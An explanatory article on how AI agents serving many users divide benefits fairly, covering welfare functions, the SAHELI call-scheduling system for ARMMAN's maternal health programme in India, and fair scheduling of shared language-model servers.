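# Distributing outcomes fairly across users when one agent serves many people

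## What one agent shares out among its users, and how a distribution is scored

A deployed AI system often serves many people at once. It may choose which patients a clinic phones this week, whose job runs next on a shared computer, or how long the cars on each road wait at a red light. These people have different needs and gain different amounts from the same help, so the system's decisions also determine who benefits and by how much. Research on how the system should divide these benefits draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and on welfare economics, which compares distributions of well-being. Here, "agent" means the single AI system whose decisions affect all the users.

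*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023), a study of digital health programmes with too few resources for everyone, gives a simple example. An agent has two units of help to divide between two groups, A and B. Without help, A has a benefit of 1 and B has a benefit of 4. Each unit adds 2 to A's benefit or 4 to B's. Giving both units to B produces the outcome (1, 12), with A's benefit written first. Giving one unit to each group produces (3, 8), and giving both to A produces (5, 4).

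Each split favours somebody. The split (1, 12) has the largest total, but A gets nothing from the agent. The split (3, 8) gives both groups equal help, but B gains twice as much from it and stays far ahead. The split (5, 4) nearly closes the gap, but each unit of help moved from B to A lowers B's outcome by 4 and raises A's by only 2.

An agent can favour some users even when nobody intended it to. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) imagine a delivery company whose agent learns to maximise completed deliveries. Total deliveries rise, but service to some addresses gets worse because the agent can earn reward more easily in dense neighbourhoods. When the engineers raise the reward for the neglected addresses, service to others gets worse.

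### The designer's four choices

Anyone who designs an agent that serves many users decides, knowingly or not, what the agent divides, between whom, over what period and by what rule. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2022) covers most of these choices, drawing on political philosophy to ask what a system distributes, between whom, which subgroups to compare and how. It considers single decisions, such as loans; when an agent serves the same people repeatedly, the designer also has to choose the period. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) separates the "measure" (what someone distributes) from the "rule" (how), and criticizes machine-learning research for often conflating the two.

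The agent may divide benefit (what a user gains), effort (the computing or working time spent on the user) or attention (the turns or contacts the user receives). Dividing one of these equally seldom divides the others equally. Killian and colleagues describe a diabetes programme that can send out only a few blood-sugar monitors each month. Some patients like the device and improve quickly. Others need it for roughly twice as long to reach a healthy state, and a third group dislike the technology but bring their blood sugar down anyway. An agent that maximises total improvement sends the monitors to the quick responders, while one that shares them equally wastes some on people who would have recovered without them.

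The recipients may be individuals or groups. Group fairness requires that groups, such as women and men, get similar outcomes on average. Individual fairness requires that people who are alike in whatever matters to the decision get similar outcomes. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes the standard case in which the two seem to conflict. An employer uses a model to choose whom to interview, finds that it favours men, and adjusts it. A man who then gets no interview objects that women with very similar qualifications got one. Binns argues that the principles themselves don't conflict, and that people who disagree about the case are making different, unstated assumptions about where the unfairness comes from and what the selection is for. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) also treats the two requirements as complementary, because group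 fairness concerns attributes that should not affect the outcome and individual fairness concerns attributes that should.

An agent can still be fair to groups without being fair to individuals, or the reverse. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, found this when they trained agents on simulated hiring and fraud detection. A hiring agent could, for example, hire women and men at equal rates while choosing carelessly among the women. Binns also describes practical problems with both requirements. Parity between women and men, and separately between racial groups, can hide unfairness to black women. Individual fairness needs a measure of how alike two people are, and it is unclear where a designer would get one.

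Fairness can be scored at each step or over a longer period. The running example in *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) is handing out doughnuts over time. If there is one doughnut a day for two people, each day is unfair on its own, but a fortnight in which they take turns is perfectly fair. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) makes the same distinction between technical work that seeks fairness among users at every step and work that scores the rewards accumulated over the whole run. The choice affects what the agent must remember. Fan and colleagues mention an assistant that buys dessert for a household with conflicting tastes, which has to know who got their favourite last week to be fair over time.

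### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. As it acts, the agent receives rewards, numbers that record how well things went. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, point out that the reward usually stands for one objective, such as total output, so that maximising it need not involve any thought of who benefits. Researchers who care about the distribution therefore replace the single number with a list that has one entry for each user. A user's return is the sum of that user's entries over the period, often with later benefits counted for less:

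G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the user's benefit at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting favors users who benefit earlier. With γ = 0.9, a user who gets one unit of benefit in each of months 1 and 3 has a return of 1.81, while a user who gets one unit in each of months 2 and 4 has a return of 1.63, though both receive two units in total.

Fairness is harder to score when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent serving two users tosses a coin at the start of each run and gives everything to the winner. The users' average returns are equal, but every run leaves one of them with nothing. Fan and colleagues therefore score each possible run and then average the scores. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, average the returns first and score the averages, which is easier to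 compute but would rate the coin toss as fair. Scoring the averages makes more sense when the agent runs the same policy many times for the same people and the luck evens out.

### Four welfare functions

The rule for dividing benefits is usually a welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's benefits into one score so that distributions can be ranked. For n users, the benefits are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ.

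The utilitarian sum is u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. It ignores who gets what. In the example the sums are 13 for (1, 12), 11 for (3, 8) and 9 for (5, 4), so the split with the highest sum gives everything to B. An agent maximises this sum if its designers add up the rewards.

Maximin makes the worst-off user or group as well off as possible. A split's score is its smallest benefit, min(u₁, …, uₙ). The three splits score 1, 3 and 4, so both units go to A.

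Nash welfare is the product u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ. Some papers use its nth root or logarithm, which gives the same ranking. The products here are 12, 24 and 20, so the even split ranks first. The measure is named after the mathematician John Nash, who studied the product in his work on bargaining. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) places it between the sum and maximin. One way to see why is that a product responds to proportional gains, so tripling A's benefit from 1 to 3 outweighs a fall of a third in B's.

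The generalized Gini function, which Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, introduced, first puts the benefits in order from smallest to largest and then takes a weighted sum:

w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

The bracketed numbers are ranks, so u₍₁₎ is the benefit of whoever is worst off, and that benefit carries the largest weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the outcome (1, 12) scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 12 = 4.3. The outcome (3, 8) scores 4.5, and (5, 4), where B is worse off, scores 4.3. The even split wins narrowly, and it is best only while the larger weight is between two thirds and three quarters. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 5.4, 5.0 and 4.4, so everything goes to B. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 3.2, 4.0 and 4.2, so everything goes to A. As Siddique, Weng and Zimmer note, nearly equal weights reproduce the ranking of the sum, and putting nearly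 all the weight on the worst off reproduces maximin.

| Help to A and B | Benefits (A, B) | Sum | Smallest benefit | Product | Generalized Gini function (0.7, 0.3) | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | (1, 12) | 13 | 1 | 12 | 4.3 | 0.42 |
| 1 and 1 | (3, 8) | 11 | 3 | 24 | 4.5 | 0.23 |
| 2 and 0 | (5, 4) | 9 | 4 | 20 | 4.3 | 0.06 |

The last column holds the Gini coefficient, which is a measure of inequality and, despite the name, a different thing from the generalized Gini function. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) calls it by far the most popular such measure. It compares every user with every other:

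G = (the sum of |uᵢ − uⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²ū)

where ū is the average benefit. For (1, 12) the sum counts the gap of 11 twice, once in each direction, and the average is 6.5, so G = 22 / (2 × 4 × 6.5), or about 0.42. The coefficient is 0 when all have the same and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything; with two users it cannot exceed 0.5. A low value is no proof of a good outcome. (4, 4) has a coefficient of 0 and so looks better than (5, 4), although it only takes something from A and gives nobody more.

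Parity between groups, the requirement that they have equal values of some stated quantity, has the same weakness. In *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen and Hooker (2021) score one version of it as 1 minus the gap between two groups' average outcomes. They object that this score takes no account of how much good the decisions do and provides no principle for choosing which groups to compare. They also tested whether a welfare function over individuals could narrow a gap between groups without information about group membership. On a German data set of 1,000 people, an ordinary prediction model rated about 70% of younger applicants and 82% of older ones as good credit risks. Allocating a loan budget to maximise the utilitarian sum favoured the older applicants. Maximising Nash welfare instead gave a more even result between young and old, but a smaller share of the requested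 loans was approved. This was one small experiment on one-off decisions, and it doesn't guarantee that the method will always help the groups a designer is concerned about.

### What a welfare function should satisfy

Economists usually judge welfare functions by a few general properties. Moulin (2002) sets out the standard ones in *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter, and Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) use close equivalents for AI agents in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

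Monotonicity means that a distribution is better if one user gets more and nobody gets less. The sum satisfies it. Nash welfare does too as long as all benefits are positive, but if one user has zero, the product is zero whatever the others have. Maximin satisfies it only in part, because (4, 5) and (4, 50) get the same score. Caragiannis and colleagues report a similar tie from Spliddit, a website that divides goods for its users. A man who had an inheritance to split with his brothers tried the demonstration with three people and five goods of equal value, and the site gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others. Somebody must end up with a single good, so maximin scores that division the same as 2, 2 and 1. The product is larger for 2, 2 and 1, and the site later switched to Nash welfare. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, satisfies monotonicity and also ranks 2, 2 and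 1 higher, because it raises the smallest benefit as far as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

Symmetry means that exchanging A's benefit with B's leaves the score unchanged. All four functions are symmetric, but some designers deliberately reject this property. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model an assistant that serves several colleagues as maximising a weighted sum of their benefits, with the weights fixed from outside. In one of their tests, a chief executive's instruction overrides an engineer's. They tested 26 language models, and leading ones frequently failed to follow the stated priorities when users' wishes conflicted. The researchers attribute this to training that assumes a single user.

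Under the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, moving some benefit from a better-off user to a worse-off one improves the distribution, provided the amount moved is less than the gap between them. Nash welfare (when all benefits are positive) and the generalized Gini function satisfy this principle. A transfer leaves the sum of benefits unchanged, so the sum fails the principle but satisfies Moulin's weaker version, which requires only that the score not fall. In an example from Fan and colleagues, the sum ranks benefits of (10, 0) for two users above (4, 4).

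These properties don't determine which split in the original example is best. The transfer principle covers benefit that moves without loss, but in the example the total falls from 13 to 11 to 9 as help moves towards A. No split is better for both groups than another. Functions that satisfy all three properties can therefore rank the splits differently, depending on how much loss they allow for a more even distribution. The ethical arguments about how much loss is justified are a separate subject.

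Moulin adds the condition that someone whose benefit is the same under every option should not influence the choice. The sum and Nash welfare meet this condition for positive benefits, but the generalized Gini function does not. For example, with weights of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 and a third user whom no split affects, the even split wins if that user's benefit is 0, but giving everything to B wins if it is 20. An agent with a large and changing population of users would therefore have to decide whom to count before it could apply such a function.

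### Units, starting points and group sizes

All of these scores assume that one user's benefit can be compared with another's. Moulin thinks this is reasonable for the distance to a clinic or the amount of a vitamin, but unreasonable for the taste for a piece of cake. Suppose someone measures A's benefit in units a tenth the size, so that the outcomes become (10, 12), (30, 8) and (50, 4). Giving everything to A is now best by the sum, and giving everything to B is best by maximin, the reverse of before. The products are 120, 240 and 200, so the even split is still best by Nash welfare. This insensitivity to units is one of Nash welfare's main practical attractions, since designers can rarely be sure that their measures for different users match.

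Nash welfare depends instead on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every benefit gives (11, 22), (13, 18) and (15, 14). The product is then largest when B gets everything, while the sum and maximin rank the splits as before. Designers therefore have to choose a starting point. Killian and colleagues count the level each group ends up with, while Hertweck and colleagues count only what the decisions add or take away. Under the second method, the benefits in the original example become (0, 8), (2, 4) and (4, 0), and maximin chooses the even split instead of giving A everything.

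Group size also matters. If A has one member and B has four, the benefits per person are (1, 3), (3, 2) and (5, 1), and maximin again switches to the even split. The Nash welfare choice doesn't change, because dividing by group size only changes the units. Killian and colleagues found that this biases Nash welfare heavily towards small groups, for which a given amount of help is a larger proportional gain. They correct for the bias by resampling people until the groups are the same size, computing the shares and scaling them back.

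### One family of rules

The sum, Nash welfare and maximin belong to a single family, the p-means. The score is the average of the benefits each raised to the power p, with the pth root taken at the end:

((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the average, which ranks distributions as the sum does. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the nth root of the product, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the smallest benefit. Chen and Hooker describe the same range under the name alpha fairness, with α = 1 − p. A designer can therefore choose p according to how much priority the worse off should get, from none at p = 1 to complete priority as p falls towards minus infinity.

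The best outcome can change abruptly as p changes. In the two-group example, giving everything to B is best for any p from 1 down to about 0.58, an even split is best from there to about −0.8, and giving everything to A is best below that. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that a small change in p can also lead to a dramatically different policy in realistic problems. They propose computing a short list of policies so that, for any p, at least one is close to the best possible. The people in charge can then compare the results and choose a policy. For a health programme that chose whom to contact, three policies were enough to guarantee at least 60% of the best attainable score at any p, and the three differed considerably in how they treated age and education groups.

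## Which mothers get a health worker's call: the SAHELI system in India

ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit, sends health advice by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. Every week, its mMitra programme plays each woman a recorded message of a minute or two, timed to the stage of her pregnancy or the age of her baby, until the child is one. The messages seem to help. ARMMAN describes a pseudo-randomized trial in the slums of Mumbai that found better infant care and knowledge among mothers. But about 22% of women drop out within three months, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective by the researchers who worked with ARMMAN. Some women have unreliable access to a phone or a network, and some don't see why regular listening matters. About 90% of the women in the programme live below the World Bank's international poverty line.

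Health workers also phone women to answer questions and encourage them to listen, but there are far too few workers to phone everyone. In *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that about 200,000 women are enrolled at any one time and that workers can make about 1,000 live calls a week. At that rate, calling every woman once would take 200 weeks, about twice as long as anyone stays in the programme. More than half of the women therefore can't get a call, whatever rule ARMMAN uses to choose whom to phone.

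SAHELI, an AI system whose name is Hindi for a female friend, chose which women to call. It went into regular use in April 2022 and had served more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in summer 2025. At 1,000 calls a week, many of those mothers must never have received a call. SAHELI allocates attention, in the form of calls, and tries to maximise how much the women listen.

### How the system ranks the women

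SAHELI uses a restless bandit, a model in which an agent can help only a few of many people at a time, and each person's condition changes with or without help. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because in the original problem a gambler chooses which machines to play. "Restless" means that the machines change even while nobody plays them.

The model works in weekly steps. Each woman is in one of two states: "engaging" if she listened to at least one message that week for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. Each week the agent either gives her a live call or doesn't. Her chance of engaging next week depends on her present state and on whether she gets a call, so the model describes her with four probabilities. A week of engagement earns a reward of 1 and any other week earns 0. The agent can make at most K calls a week and tries to maximise the utilitarian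 sum of all the women's rewards, with later weeks counting for less.

Computing the best possible schedule is impractical, because the women compete for the same calls and the number of combined states doubles with each extra woman. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut, which is to score each woman separately and call the K women with the highest scores. To find a woman's score, imagine that the agent earns a subsidy λ for every week in which it does not call her. If a call would help her, a small subsidy is not worth taking, but a large enough one is. Her Whittle index is the subsidy at which the two actions become equally good:

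W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call) = Q(s, call)

Here s is her current state, and Q is the total reward, including subsidies, that the agent can expect from her if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The index measures the value of calling her now, in weeks of listening.

A simple case shows what raises the index. Suppose calls help only women who have stopped listening. Such a woman starts again next week with probability p without a call and p′ with one, and a woman who is already listening continues with probability q. With discount factor γ, the index of a woman who has stopped is

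W = γ(p′ − p) / (1 − γ(q − p))

Suppose γ and q are both 0.9, and three women have stopped. A call raises Asha's chance of returning from 0.1 to 0.4, which gives her an index of 0.96. It raises Bina's chance from 0.4 to 0.7, the same increase, but her index is only 0.49 because she would probably return soon anyway. It raises Chitra's chance from 0.1 to 0.38, which gives her an index of 0.90.

An agent that looked only one week ahead would treat Asha and Bina alike. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) simulated a population in which some people lapse and return by themselves while others may never come back. Looking only one week ahead could do worse than choosing people at random, while the Whittle index did well throughout.

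These probabilities are unknown for a woman who has just enrolled, so Mate and colleagues estimated them from the records of 4,238 earlier participants. They sorted these women into 40 clusters by how their listening changed from week to week without calls, and trained a model to predict a new woman's cluster from her registration details, which include age, education, income, language and who owns the phone. Everyone in a cluster gets the same four probabilities, so there are only 80 possible index values, one for each cluster in each state. A woman's income or education can therefore affect whether she gets a call, although nobody programmed the agent to favour any group.

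Researchers call this two-stage learning, because the system first predicts the probabilities as accurately as it can and then plans the calls. A later version of SAHELI used decision-focused learning, which trains the prediction model to maximize the listening that the resulting calls would produce. If the model misjudges a woman who is far below the cut-off for a call, the list stays the same, but a small error about a woman near the cut-off can send the call to the wrong person. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods in simulation and found that two-stage learning predicted the probabilities more accurately but made worse decisions about whom to call.

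### Two trials of listening

The pilot began in April 2021 with 23,003 women, whom the researchers randomly divided into three groups of nearly equal size. In one group, health workers called the women with the highest Whittle indices, about 225 each week. In another, they called the same number in order of enrolment. ARMMAN called women in the third group only if they asked. Everyone continued to receive the voice messages, and the health workers did not know which group a woman belonged to.

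Listening usually declines over time, so Mate and colleagues counted "engagement drops". A woman who was engaging at the start adds one drop for each later week in which she is not, and a woman who was not engaging at the start subtracts one for each later week in which she is. After seven weeks, the group without health worker calls had 1,944 drops. The index policy prevented 622 drops (32%), and calling women in turn prevented 101 (5.2%). Only the index policy's effect was statistically significant (p = 0.044, against p = 0.74 for calling in turn).

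A second trial tested decision-focused learning on 9,000 women. One group of 3,000 received no live calls, and the other two received 300 calls a week for six weeks, with a different learning method used in each. The group without live calls had 1,765 drops.

| Trial | How the agent chose women | Women in the group | Calls a week | Drops prevented | Cut in drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Whittle index, two-stage | 7,668 | 225 | 622 | 32% |
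| Pilot | In turn, by date of enrolment | 7,668 | 225 | 101 | 5.2% |
| Second trial | Whittle index, decision-focused | 3,000 | 300 | 560 | 31% |
| Second trial | Whittle index, two-stage | 3,000 | 300 | 181 | 10% |

The pilot's records show why the index did better. In the first week, every index call went to a woman who was not engaging, compared with 64% of the calls made in turn. By the seventh week, 31.2% of those women in the index group were listening again, compared with 13.7% in the other group. Over the whole pilot, each index call prevented about 0.4 drops in engagement, and each call made in turn prevented about 0.06.

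The evidence that the index beats calling in turn is weaker than the evidence that it beats no calls, because the direct comparison with calling in turn gave p = 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The pilot was also too short to give everyone a turn. At 225 calls a week, one round of 7,668 women would take 34 weeks, and the pilot lasted seven. Two-stage learning cut drops by 32% in the pilot but by only 10% in the second trial, where health workers made far more calls per woman.

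### The survey of health behaviour

Listening to messages is useful only if mothers learn or do something as a result. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 34,453 women who registered in the last three months of 2023. They randomly split the women into two arms and had SAHELI select 4,495 women from each, but health workers called only those selected in one arm. The researchers then compared selected women from the two arms who had similar Whittle indices.

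Interviewers phoned women from both lists after they had given birth, without knowing who had received a live call. According to the retrospective by Verma and colleagues, 3,024 women were phoned and 1,554 (51%) completed the interview. In the first two of the three cohorts, 30.6% of the women in the call group were still taking calcium after delivery, compared with 24.4% of the others (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). Women in the call group also scored higher on a question about the baby's birth weight, 0.836 against 0.766 (p = 0.008). The third cohort showed no significant difference, which the researchers attribute to its women listening more from the start.

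The researchers describe all three improvements as statistically significant, but the iron result misses the usual threshold of p < 0.05. They also report results for 22 questions, and chance alone would be expected to put about one of those below 0.05. None of the three improvements passes a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of questions and so requires p to be below about 0.002.

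The birth-weight result is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect heavier babies or chance rather than better knowledge. In both groups, 99% of the women said they knew their baby's weight, and the scoring counted an answer as correct only if it was 2.5 or more, apparently in kilograms. Dasgupta and colleagues treat the result as a sign that mothers knew an important fact about their babies.

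Another problem is that the call group included only women who had answered the live call, while the comparison group was not limited this way. Women who answer calls from a health programme may be more likely to follow its advice, and matching on the Whittle index does not necessarily remove that difference. Finally, because the survey compared women chosen by the index with similar women who got no call, it cannot show whether the index improves health more than calling women in turn would.

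### The women just below the cut-off

The pilot shows a conflict between giving everyone the same attention and getting the most benefit. Calling in turn gave each woman a place in the queue but produced no clear gain in listening. The index prevented six times as many drops with the same number of calls by concentrating the calls on fewer clusters. It selected women from only four clusters in the first week and seven in the second, while calling in turn reached 20.

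Under a ranking, small differences can also decide who gets a call. Chitra gains nearly as much from a call as Asha, but if there are enough women like Asha to use up the week's calls, nobody like Chitra gets one, and the same can happen the following week. Killian and colleagues object that, under the Whittle index, a person who would benefit but seems slightly less efficient to help may never receive anything.

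SAHELI's other rules reduce this effect. In the deployed system each woman could get only one live call, partly because ARMMAN discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening did not change. Once Asha has had her call, she leaves the queue and Chitra moves up. But new women are always enrolling, and if enough of them have high indices, Chitra may leave the programme before her turn. Even without a live call, she would still receive the weekly messages, and in the pilot any woman could request a live call by ringing ARMMAN and hanging up.

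The limit of one call also causes a problem because the Whittle index assumes that the agent can help the same person again. An agent that can call a mother only once may do better to wait until she needs the call more. Xiong and colleagues simulated patients who use breathing machines for sleep apnoea and could each receive help once. The ordinary Whittle policy achieved only 46% of the best possible total. They designed a new index that accounts for the option to wait, which performed well in their simulations.

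### Guaranteeing everyone a chance

One remedy is to guarantee each person a minimum chance of a call. In *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021) propose ProbFair, an algorithm that finds the policy with the highest total reward while keeping each person's chance of a call at each step between lower and upper bounds that the designer sets. The lower bound cannot exceed K/N, the number of calls divided by the number of people, because a guarantee of K/N already uses every call.

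With ARMMAN's numbers, K/N is 0.5% a week. A floor of half that, 0.25%, would use 500 of the 1,000 weekly calls and leave the other 500 for the women with the highest indices. A woman with only the guaranteed chance would have about a 12% probability of getting a call within a year. Equal chances for everyone would raise this to only 23%. The guarantee means that no woman is permanently excluded by design, but it replaces many of the most productive calls and still leaves most women without a call in a given year.

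*Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) lists several fairness rules from earlier research, including a stricter one that requires the agent to help every person at least once in each fixed period. That guarantee is impossible at ARMMAN's scale, because the period would have to be at least 200 weeks.

A welfare function can also determine each person's chance of getting help. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) applies one to each person's expected benefit, which is the chance of getting help multiplied by the average gain from it. Suppose there is one call for two women, one of whom would gain 1 and the other 3. The utilitarian sum gives the call to the second woman. Maximin gives the first a three-quarters chance, so both have an expected benefit of 0.75. Nash welfare gives each a one-half chance, regardless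 of the size of their gains.

In this model, Nash welfare amounts to an equal lottery. That conclusion depends on the assumptions that people get nothing without help and that the average gain from helping someone stays the same over time. Neither assumption fits ARMMAN's programme, where many women listen without a call and the value of calling them changes from week to week. The method is attractive because the agent learns the gains from the results and does not need to know them in advance.

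### Dividing the calls between groups

Equal chances do not guarantee equal outcomes, so Killian and colleagues look at outcomes. Their method first divides the weekly budget between groups, then uses the Whittle index to choose people within each group.

For maximin, the agent starts with no calls assigned and estimates the average outcome in each group. It assigns one call to the group with the lowest average, re-estimates that group's outcome, and repeats until no calls remain. For Nash welfare, each call goes to the group whose outcome would rise by the largest proportion. The researchers add their resampling correction to offset the bias towards small groups.

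They tested both methods only in simulation. One population had 100 people in five groups. Three groups responded to help, each slightly less than the one before, and two hardly responded. Using the ordinary index, the agent helped mainly the first two groups and neglected the third. When the agent could help 20 people at each step, maximin made outcomes about 20 times more equal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, and the corrected Nash method about 10 times, with almost no loss in total benefit.

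When there was enough help for 33 people, maximin did less well. It kept sending help to the two groups that hardly benefited, because they remained the worst off. The corrected Nash method shared the help among the three groups that responded. Without the correction, Nash welfare gave far too much to the third group, which had only five members.

In a simulated maternal health programme, the equitable policies lowered total benefit by at most 15% and made outcomes two to four times more equal. The result is little evidence about poorer or less educated mothers, because the researchers grouped the women by how likely they were to respond to a call. The agent could also call 60 of the 200 women (30%) every week, a far larger share than ARMMAN can reach.

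These simulations give the agent each person's probabilities. A real programme has to estimate them, and errors about a group could distort that group's share of the calls. Verma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits*, extend decision-focused learning to this problem by taking the division between groups into account when training the predictions. They report much greater equity with little loss of total benefit on synthetic and real-world data sets.

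### Moving calls to mothers at higher risk

In interviews for *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024), ARMMAN's staff raised a different concern, that the agent gave similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk. ARMMAN scores risk from 0 to 3, with one point each for education below a threshold, income below a threshold and not owning the phone. It has found that the score correlates strongly with later health outcomes. In a 2021 deployment in Mumbai, a large share of the calls went to women with scores of 0 or 1. Staff thought these women had less to gain because they already had other resources.

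The agent's behavior followed from its reward, which counted a week of listening by a low-risk mother as much as one by a high-risk mother. In simulation, Jain and colleagues tried the obvious solution of changing the rewards by hand. They made low-risk women unattractive to call and left the rewards for high-risk women as they were. The agent then concentrated on a minority of the high-risk women, leaving 388 of the 597 with no chance of a call.

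Their alternative, WHIRL, learns rewards from staff feedback. A manager looks at who received calls over the previous ten weeks and gives a general instruction, such as moving calls from women with scores of 0 or 1 to women with scores of 2 or 3. The program edits the past record to match, picking individual women at random from the relevant categories. It then searches for rewards that would have led the agent to make the calls in the edited record. It simulates the coming weeks under the old and new rewards so that the manager can accept the change or give new instructions.

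In simulations based on 2,127 women from the Mumbai data, WHIRL moved many calls to high-risk mothers and left only seven of them with no chance of a call. Listening rose among women with scores of 2 and 3 and fell in some lower-risk groups, but the gains were often small. One instruction raised calls to less educated mothers by 25% and their listening by 0.4%. For mothers who did not own their phones, calls rose by 54% and listening by 1%. Redirecting calls may therefore do little to change who benefits, at least while calls are so scarce. Jain and colleagues say the method needs more work before deployment.

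Favouring one group can also harm another that nobody mentioned. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, studied systems in which health workers write their priorities in ordinary language and a language model turns them into rewards. When the researchers asked an earlier system to prioritise low-income women, simulated benefits rose for those women but fell for highly educated women. In the researchers' own version, also tested in simulation, the language model writes many candidate rewards and a separate program scores each one against every request. Staff choose whether the program picks the candidate with the best sum, product or minimum of these scores, and they can add avoiding side effects as another request.

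In *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Singh, Tambe and Taneja instead measure how much the women an agent selects differ from the population as a whole. Their method adds a penalty that grows with this difference, and they tested it on a real maternal care data set. A selection that matches the population would keep the agent from passing over poorer women, but it would not give them the extra priority that ARMMAN's staff wanted.

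There is little field evidence on these questions. The researchers balanced the groups in the 9,000-person trial on social and demographic features, and the analysis of the pilot adjusted for registration details. These steps make the averages more trustworthy but do not show which women benefited. Mate and colleagues, Dasgupta and colleagues and the 2026 retrospective report average effects, without separate results by income or education. ARMMAN does not collect information on caste or religion, so nobody can use the Mumbai data to check for gaps along those lines.

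## Dividing a shared AI server among its users

Most women in ARMMAN's programme never get a call, whereas a company that runs a language model usually answers every customer eventually. If it divides its computers unevenly, some customers wait much longer than others. The agent is the scheduler, the program that decides whose request the chips work on next. It divides effort, in the form of chip time and memory, and has no information about what an answer is worth to the person who asked.

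A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes all the tokens in a request together, then writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. Writing only one answer at a time would leave most of a chip's computing capacity unused, so a server handles many people's requests in a batch. When one answer ends, a waiting request takes its place.

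Requests in the same batch slow each other down, and they also share the chip's memory. While the model works on a request, it stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache, which grows with the text. When the memory is full, new requests have to wait. The scheduler can't plan exactly for this, because nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has finished it. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives this uncertainty as a main reason why methods from computer networks don't carry over directly, since a router can read the size of each packet before sending it.

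### First come, first served and limits on requests

The simplest rule is first come, first served, which was the default in common serving software when Sheng and colleagues wrote. Under this rule, a customer who sends many requests at once can fill the queue, and everyone behind has to wait. They demonstrated this with ten minutes of traffic based on records from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They treated the requests for each of 27 models as coming from a separate client and sent them all to one server. A few clients sent far more than the rest, and response times rose sharply for everybody.

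Providers often respond by limiting how many requests each customer can make per minute. But requests differ in size, so a customer who sends 2,000-token requests gets ten times as much work from the server as one who sends the same number of 200-token requests. The limit also applies even when the server has spare capacity. With a limit of five requests a minute, the server in the experiment processed 340 tokens a second, compared with 777 under first come, first served. A limit of 30 a minute raised this to 747, but waiting times were close to those with no limit.

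### The Virtual Token Counter

Network engineers solved a similar problem with fair queueing. If n customers share a connection, each is entitled to at least 1/n of it, and whatever one customer leaves unused goes to the others. Sheng and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in an algorithm called the Virtual Token Counter, or VTC. It keeps a running count of the work done for each customer:

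count = w₁ × (input tokens) + w₂ × (output tokens)

The researchers set the input-token weight w₁ to 1 and the output-token weight w₂ to 2, following OpenAI's prices at the time, because output takes more work. Whenever the batch has room, the scheduler takes the next request from the waiting customer with the lowest count. It adds the weighted input tokens to that customer's count when the request enters the batch, and each weighted output token as the model generates it, so it doesn't have to predict the answer's length.

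Suppose Ana sends 2,000-token documents and gets 500-token summaries, while Ben asks 100-token questions and gets 200-token answers. If output tokens count double, each of Ana's requests adds 3,000 to her count and each of Ben's adds 500 to his. If both always have requests waiting, the server answers about six of Ben's questions for each document it summarizes for Ana.

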